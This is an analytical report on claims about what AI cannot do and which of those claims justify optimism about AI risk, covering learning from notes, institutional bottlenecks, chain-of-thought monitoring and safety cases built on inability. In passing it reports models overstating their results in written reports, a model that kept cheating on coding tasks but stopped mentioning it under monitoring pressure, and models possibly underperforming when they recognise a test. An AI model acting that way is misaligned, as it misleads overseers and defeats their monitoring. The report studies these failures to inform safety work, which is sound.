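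Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is a better reason to doubt that AI can replace Epoch's staff today than a failure on a puzzle would be. But an average of 65% doesn't mean that a model could take over 65% of the work. It might finish some tasks and fail others completely, or it might leave every task about a third unfinished, in which case a person might have to redo most of the work.

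The results come from one small research organization, and they are dated. In an earlier experiment, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job and found that AI failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

Another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their written reports also overstated the results, so a manager who read only the reports would have overrated the work.

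Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. But they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Tests of discovery generally have this difficulty, because later models may learn a published answer in training. A fair test then needs a new problem.

One solution is a shadow evaluation, in which researchers give an AI agent the main question from an unpublished paper and plenty of resources, then compare its work with the original. In the first such tests, agents did all the engineering for two projects, but the original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' limitations partly to a lack of creativity and judgment. It leaves open how quickly better training and scaffolds could overcome them, and describes plans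 for further shadow evaluations to find out.

These gaps may last longer than the failures at planning and puzzles did, because the results are harder to check. No program can reliably tell whether a research plan is worth pursuing, and people may disagree about it for years. A new training method is easier to check because one can measure how well the resulting model performs, although each measurement may take a lot of computing time. So models may learn to invent training methods before they learn to choose good research questions. Slow or compute-intensive feedback is a reason to expect a gap to close slowly, but it doesn't show that the gap can't close.

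### Learning on the job with fixed weights

Some skeptics argue that AI systems can't replace workers because the systems don't learn from experience. A new employee gradually learns how a company works, whereas a model's weights normally stay the same after its developer releases it.

Whether that is true depends on what counts as learning. A system can learn in its weights, where experience changes the numbers inside the network, or through notes and context, where it stores new information as text or programs that the model reads or runs later. Suppose the courier firm's agent finds that one customer's gate is locked until nine and writes this in a file. The next morning, the scaffold puts the note into the prompt, and the agent plans a better route even though its weights haven't changed.

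If learning means changing weights, then a model with fixed weights can't learn, but only by definition. This is the same mistake as defining planning by the way a person plans. The claim is more interesting if learning means getting better at a job through experience, by whatever method.

No known proof rules out learning by a system whose underlying model stays fixed. Qiao and colleagues' theorem about agents suggests that such learning is possible, since a fixed transformer with an outside memory can in principle imitate any computer program, including one that learns. Similarly, a laptop can run new software without any change to its processor. The theorem assumes ideal weights and unlimited memory, though, so it doesn't establish how well any real agent would learn.

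The best evidence from late 2026 comes from the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. On the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praises the model for solving tasks in new environments and for learning to do so efficiently. The model's weights were the same in every game, and it scored much lower under the Standard scaffold, which discarded its private reasoning. This suggests that much of what it learned was in the retained context.

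That refutes the broad claim that a system with fixed weights can't learn anything new, but it doesn't show that one could learn a job. A game has fixed rules and a clear way to win, while an employee may take months to learn which clients need careful handling. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that language models could already learn from very few examples in context, but only for a limited set of tasks. That set has since grown, though nobody knows how far it extends.

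Learning through notes has several disadvantages. A model can read only so much text at once, so the scaffold has to summarize old notes or choose which ones to show, and it may leave out one the model needs. A mistaken note can also do lasting harm, as the agent's wrong rule about refueling stations did in the ARC-AGI-3 game LS20. And some skills are hard to put into words. If a model has trouble seeing whether a parcel is damaged, a page of advice may not help much, just as extra reasoning barely helped with the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam.

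A developer can also update a model's weights, as Frieder's entry in the ARC Prize competition did. A company could retrain a model on records of an agent's work, although it would have to check that retraining hadn't made the model worse at something else. So even if notes turned out to be inadequate for some jobs, the limit would apply only to models run with fixed weights.

AI systems may be unable to learn a job through notes, but nobody has measured this well yet. A direct test would give an agent equally hard tasks in its first week and its twelfth, then repeat the later tasks with its notes erased. If it did better in the twelfth week only when it had its notes, it would have learned through them. Comparing its improvement with that of new employees would show whether it learned fast enough to be useful. ARC-AGI-3 can't show this because its games are much shorter than a job.

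## Which limit claims can support optimism about AI risk

A skeptic who argues that the danger from AI is small because AI cannot do something may mean that a catastrophe is impossible, that it is far off, that people would see it coming, or only that today's systems are safe to use. Each conclusion needs a different kind of limit to support it. The division in the table is this report's own.

| Inference | What it needs |
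|---|---|
| No system can do F, so a catastrophe is impossible or bounded | A function limit, and proof that the harm requires F |
| This kind of AI can't do F, so there is time | A delivery limit that takes long to overcome |
| AI does F in readable text, so people can watch it | A delivery limit that stays in place |
| This system, tested now, can't do F, so present risk is low | A limit of one system, with some margin |

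### "No system can do it, so a catastrophe is impossible"

Suppose somebody proved that no computer could break a certain bank's encryption. A thief could still trick an employee into revealing a password. The proof would make the money safe only if every robbery required breaking the encryption.

To rule out catastrophe, a limit claim therefore also needs proof that every route to catastrophe requires F. This is usually harder to prove than the limit itself, because nobody has a complete list of the routes.

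Prediction is a good test case because part of the limit is proved. No system can forecast better than the available evidence allows, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to that ceiling for geopolitical events. Even if they are right, the ceiling mainly counts against scenarios in which an AI system foresees years of events and carries out a long plan that depends on them. A system that can watch what happens and adjust needs much less foresight. It also only has to do better than the people trying to stop it, whose foresight is limited too.

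Repeated attempts also reduce the need for foresight. If each attempt at some harm has a probability *q* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each of twenty independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, even if nobody can predict which one. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a failed attack warns the defenders and may lead them to shut the system down. Poor foresight makes harm less reliable, but I know of no argument that it makes harm impossible.

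Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on a different limit, the speed at which institutions can adopt AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. A hospital that wants to use a new system has to test it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes, and a better model doesn't speed up most of this.

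The view of AI as normal technology is a claim about how quickly society will change, not about what AI can't do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which addressed common misreadings, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in one heading that readers who had come round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not understand it. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will do more than capabilities to set the pace at which society is transformed.

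Some critics overlook the difference between what AI can do and what institutions will let it do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) writes that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything a person can, and that the burden of proof now falls on those who say it can't. That is a fair challenge to many claims about AI's limits, but someone could accept that AI will be able to do everything a doctor does and still expect hospitals to take twenty years to allow it.

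The bottleneck view doesn't depend on AI failing at anything, so no new model can directly disprove it. But it supports optimism only about harms that depend on other people's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues discuss medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Someone developing a biological weapon wouldn't face that delay, because they wouldn't need to run clinical trials.

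Physical bottlenecks are better protection because they apply to criminals too. Someone making a biological weapon still has to get the materials, grow the organism and find out whether it works. Advice from an AI system may help with those steps, but it doesn't remove them. How much protection the bottlenecks give depends on the harm, and they give little against a cyberattack, which needs hardly any physical work.

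Slow institutions can even add to the danger. If attackers use AI to find a flaw in hospital software within days, but hospitals take a year to install the fix, the delay helps the attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues don't infer safety from bottlenecks. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want defenses beyond aligning models (making them act as their developers intend) and restricting who gets them. They treat finding a bottleneck as only "the *starting point* of analysis". In medicine, for example, the next question is whether computer simulation or better regulation could make drug testing faster. That approach seems right, but it means that bottlenecks can change and that people have good reasons to remove some of them.

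Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, objects in *Foom & Doom 1* that the view overestimates the work needed to fit AI to each new use. Byrnes compares three expectations about a task such as industrial design. Economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to make AI work there. Many people who expect powerful language models think other AI systems will do this work. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because a sufficiently general AI could work out the job for itself, as a person does. If so, one technical bottleneck disappears. Legal bottlenecks would remain, since even a surgeon who could learn any operation in an afternoon would need a license, but they would stop only a system whose users wanted to follow the law.

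In a further argument about losing control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a system would have to prove reliable in less important settings long before anybody gave it power over important decisions. Problems would then show up while they were still small.

This depends on organizations extending access step by step. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz covers topics from Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong, if still inadequate, safety culture. If a developer like that can give agents such access, it is unwise to assume that organizations will deploy AI gradually, even though doing so is good policy.

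### "This kind of AI can't do it, so there is time"

A delivery limit can support the weaker conclusion that dangerous AI may be years away. If language models lack something that a dangerous system would need, somebody first has to invent a different kind of AI. Whether the delay is a reason for optimism depends on what one expects of the replacement.

Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes both think that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but they disagree about almost everything that follows from this limit. In the 2024 interview in which he discussed the independence assumption, LeCun said that reaching that level would take at least a decade and probably much more. He also expects it to happen gradually, and in his Harvard lecture he proposed a design with built-in objectives and guardrails that he thinks would keep such a system safe.

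Byrnes doubts that a language model, whatever scaffold or further training it gets, will ever be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. In this report's terms, that is a delivery limit that covers all language models. Some algorithm can do this, though, because people can. On Byrnes's view, the human brain runs on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and sooner or later someone will rediscover it or invent something similar.

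| | LeCun | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will reach human-level general ability | No | No |
| Another kind of AI will | Yes | Yes |
| When | At least a decade from 2024, probably much more | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| How it will arrive | Gradually | Suddenly |
| How hard it will be to control | Manageable with the right design | Much harder than language models |

The two agree on the limit claim, which is in the first row. LeCun's optimism comes from the last three rows. Someone persuaded only that language models can't do F has no reason yet to side with one of them over the other.

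Byrnes's more alarming estimates concern what happens after the discovery. He estimates that a human-level system could be trained from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics processor, and that going from a system that looks irrelevant to one far beyond human ability might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system, and monitoring every large data center would do little to help a government stop them.

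I don't find these numbers well supported. Byrnes bases the hardware estimate largely on opinions about what the brain computes, and says the essay doesn't defend it. Byrnes also states the claim about language models as a belief, without arguing for it. The brain shows that some physical system can found a company, but not that the algorithm is simple or that one person could find it. Researchers haven't found it after decades of work and billions of dollars. But LeCun's expectation of a slow and manageable transition is also a guess. Byrnes (2026) restated the basic position in *My AGI safety research* on December 4, so the past year's progress in language models hasn't changed it.

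How much time does a missing invention buy? The blog Astral Codex Ten tries to put a number on this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will typically last about *T* more. One version that fits the post's figures gives the probability of waiting more than another *t* years as

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago. If the next invention has to be equally important, *T* is 9, so there is a 50% chance that it comes within nine years and a 25% chance that it comes within three. If it has to be as important as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years. Many people who expect language models to become dangerous without a new invention have similar dates in mind.

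A rough calculation shows what this does to the skeptical argument. Suppose a person is 80% sure that language models will never be dangerous. If they can be, this person gives it a 50% chance of happening within three years. If they can't, a new kind of AI has a 25% chance of arriving in that time, and becomes dangerous as soon as it does. The overall probability is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 30%

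compared with 50% for somebody who is sure that language models can get there. These inputs are invented, but they show that even a confident belief in the limit may lower the short-term risk by less than half.

The same rule gives a 25% chance that the invention takes more than 27 years, and a skeptic could cite that figure just as fairly. The rule is a very weak guide because it rests on the length of one gap. One objection discussed in the post is that later inventions may be harder to find. The post's reply is that growing numbers of researchers usually make up for this. According to the post, the first successful commercial product also came five years after the transformer mostly because developers had to scale up, and they now have the computers.

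Language models might also shorten the wait by helping to invent their replacement. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, but only in the way that programming libraries or search engines are. Later reports count against that comparison. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, and Mowshowitz repeats a critic's point that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

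Proving a conjecture is different from inventing a new kind of AI, and a proof is far easier to check. The tests of open-ended research in the previous section give reason to doubt that current models could invent one alone. But it is no longer quite right to forecast only how long people would need.

However long it takes to replace language models, the time is useful if people spend it on preparations that will still apply afterward. Rules for large data centers and methods for checking language models may not. Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models even help the researchers trying to replace them, since those researchers can present their own work as the safer alternative. On this view, a skeptic who argues that language models are a dead end should not conclude that safety research can wait, because the research would be most useful before a replacement arrives.

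The inference also holds only if overcoming the limit requires a new kind of AI. Planning looked like such a limit to some skeptics in 2024, but a change in training removed much of it within seven months.

### "It does it in readable text, so people can watch"

A third ground for optimism holds even if AI is capable of dangerous things, as long as it can't do them without leaving a record that people can read.

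The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made an early case for this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, in their sense, is a language model inside a scaffold that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. The scaffold gives the model these sentences and stores the next plan the model writes. A person can therefore find out what the agent is going to do by reading its stored plans.

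One argument for optimism rests on a comparison between language agents and systems that learn a goal by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a developer can easily reward the wrong thing by mistake, or the system can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In both cases, the goal is hard to locate among the system's numerical parameters. A developer gives a language agent its goal in words. The agent may still misread them, but language models are fairly good at understanding what people mean by a request.

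The argument depends on the delivery mechanism. Planning itself doesn't require English sentences. Agents planned in English in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't keep track of a long plan without the scaffold's help. A skeptic would cite that limit as a weakness, but it was also the reason people could see the plan.

Models have since been trained to do much of that work themselves, and the readable text has moved from the scaffold's files into their chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a large group that included researchers from several leading AI companies describes a monitor, usually another AI system, that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehavior (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The software can then block the action or pass the case to a person.

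"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons to think that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought will find something. For hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write out intermediate steps. For easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning even though they don't have to. The first reason is stronger, because further training could change the tendency. The experiments that erased chains of thought suggest that models did need the written steps for at least some tasks.

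But a model needs to write out its reasoning only when the task is hard. Planning a courier route through a hundred addresses takes many steps. Approving a false invoice takes one word, and a model might settle on that word within a single pass and then write an innocent explanation. So the argument supports optimism more about long, complicated schemes than about simple bad decisions, although a long scheme may consist of simple decisions spread over many calls.

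The text may also be a poor guide to what the model is doing, as Kambhampati and colleagues found. But a monitor only needs the plan to appear somewhere in the text, even if some sentences are inaccurate.

Training can also remove the evidence of a behavior without removing the behavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Training a model not to write worrying things is a natural response to seeing them in its chain of thought, but it can make the monitor useless. Developers don't always avoid putting this kind of pressure on reasoning. Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report has a section on the company exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "Quite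 a Lot".

Absorption can even remove the text altogether. The small transformer that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply ended up giving perfect answers without writing any steps. That result is encouraging about what transformers can learn, but it leaves anyone who was relying on the steps with nothing to read. Latent reasoning would have the same effect.

Even when a model's reasoning is written as text, outsiders may be unable to read it. They couldn't read GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, for example. A claim that people can read a model's reasoning may mean that only a few employees of one company can.

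Someone also has to monitor the agents. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve misbehavior, and a monitor catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It will catch nine of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A company can run a second check on the flagged cases, but if it only raises the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable, it may miss the misbehavior.

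Korbak and colleagues know most of this and call the opportunity fragile, but they argue that developers can protect it. They recommend measuring how well monitors work on each new model, publishing the results, and treating any decline in their performance as a drawback when deciding how to train a model or whether to release it.

I think this is the right answer. Developers normally try to remove the limits in this report, but they would have to keep reasoning readable deliberately, perhaps even after a rival finds that hidden reasoning is faster or cheaper. They would also have to keep checking that the monitor works, because a lack of alerts could mean either that the model is behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working. They could plant known misbehavior and see whether the monitor finds it. They could also measure the hardest task a model can do without writing anything, and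 compare it with the reasoning a harmful plan would require.

### "This system, tested now, can't do it, so present risk is low"

The most modest inference is the one developers use when they decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent it from causing one, it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

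An inability argument is the simplest of these. If a system can't do serious damage in any realistic setting, nobody has to find out what it would do with the chance. The argument needs no proof about language models and no prediction about 2030. It needs good tests, which in this report's terms should do the following:

1. Name the harm and a function that the harm requires, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in well-defended software.
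2. Test something easier than the harm itself, so that a system that fails the test would surely fail at the harm.
3. Try as hard to get a success as a determined misuser would, with tools, many attempts and further training.
4. Leave room for better scaffolds that somebody may build later.
5. Say what would make the result out of date.

The third step matters because a model that refuses a task, or fails it in a half-hearted test, may still be able to do it. A model might also do worse on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developer didn't intend, with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, that models recognize tests more often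 than it believes, and that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

For the fourth step, it helps to put the margin in units of time. If a harm requires tasks *m* times as long as the current system can manage, and that length keeps growing tenfold a year, as METR estimates, the margin lasts

12 × log₁₀(*m*) months

If the tasks a system can complete are too short by a factor of three, the margin is less than six months. If somebody finds a scaffold that doubles the length of task it can complete, about two months are left. Scaffolds can easily make that much difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, though a score on games doesn't convert into task length. The calculation uses tasks that a system completes half the time, but an attacker might be satisfied with one success in fifty.

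METR's 2026 evaluations show how hard it has become to make these arguments with tests. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research and development was very low. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't use the tasks to put an upper limit on what it could do.

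METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Part of the evidence was that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures and information to focus on. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests on a different sort of evidence from a failed test. When a model passes every test they have, testers who argue that it lacks a capability have to rely on trends, observed weaknesses and what the developer tells them.

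For its next evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on the record of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented these with its own tests, which it had ten business days to run. Three weeks later METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and warned that this work wasn't meant to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

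In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, as the company had claimed in its August report. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or training in good behavior. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

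The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

This is a real risk assessment that relies mostly on an inability argument. Its conclusion is reasonable while the inability lasts, but developers are working hard to remove it. If good monitoring and well-tested alignment also kept the risk low, a more capable model would weaken only one of three reasons for expecting low risk. According to METR, monitoring and alignment weren't yet strong enough to rely on instead.

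The margin already shows signs of shrinking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". The post also reports that models now do too well on the company's best task-based tests of automated research for the results to be informative. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

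Outsiders can't fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In biology, Anthropic can no longer rely on one claim that its models lack a dangerous ability, but it can still rely on another. The company has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in September 2026. In November it decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that tests of this kind would catch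 a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

For known weapons, Anthropic therefore can't rely on its models' inability and depends on safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. These can fail unnoticed. The cybersecurity blog reports that the company's rating of this risk also got worse in August, after it disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. For new kinds of weapons, inability still supports the conclusion that the risk is low. But Anthropic also updated its definition of that threshold in its August report, so a statement that a model "has not crossed it" is clear only if it specifies which version of the definition applies.

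A claim of this kind needs renewing whenever one of its five parts changes. The obvious change is a new model, but others include further training, a new tool, wider access, or a discovery by outsiders that the same model can do much more with a better scaffold. Developers sometimes try to cover the next model in advance. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. This saves work when a new model is only slightly different, provided somebody checks that it is within the scope.

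Renewal also assumes that the developer can act on a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off when a new scaffold makes it dangerous. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and improve the software around it. The original tests would therefore have to leave a margin for every scaffold that people might build for as long as the model is worth using.
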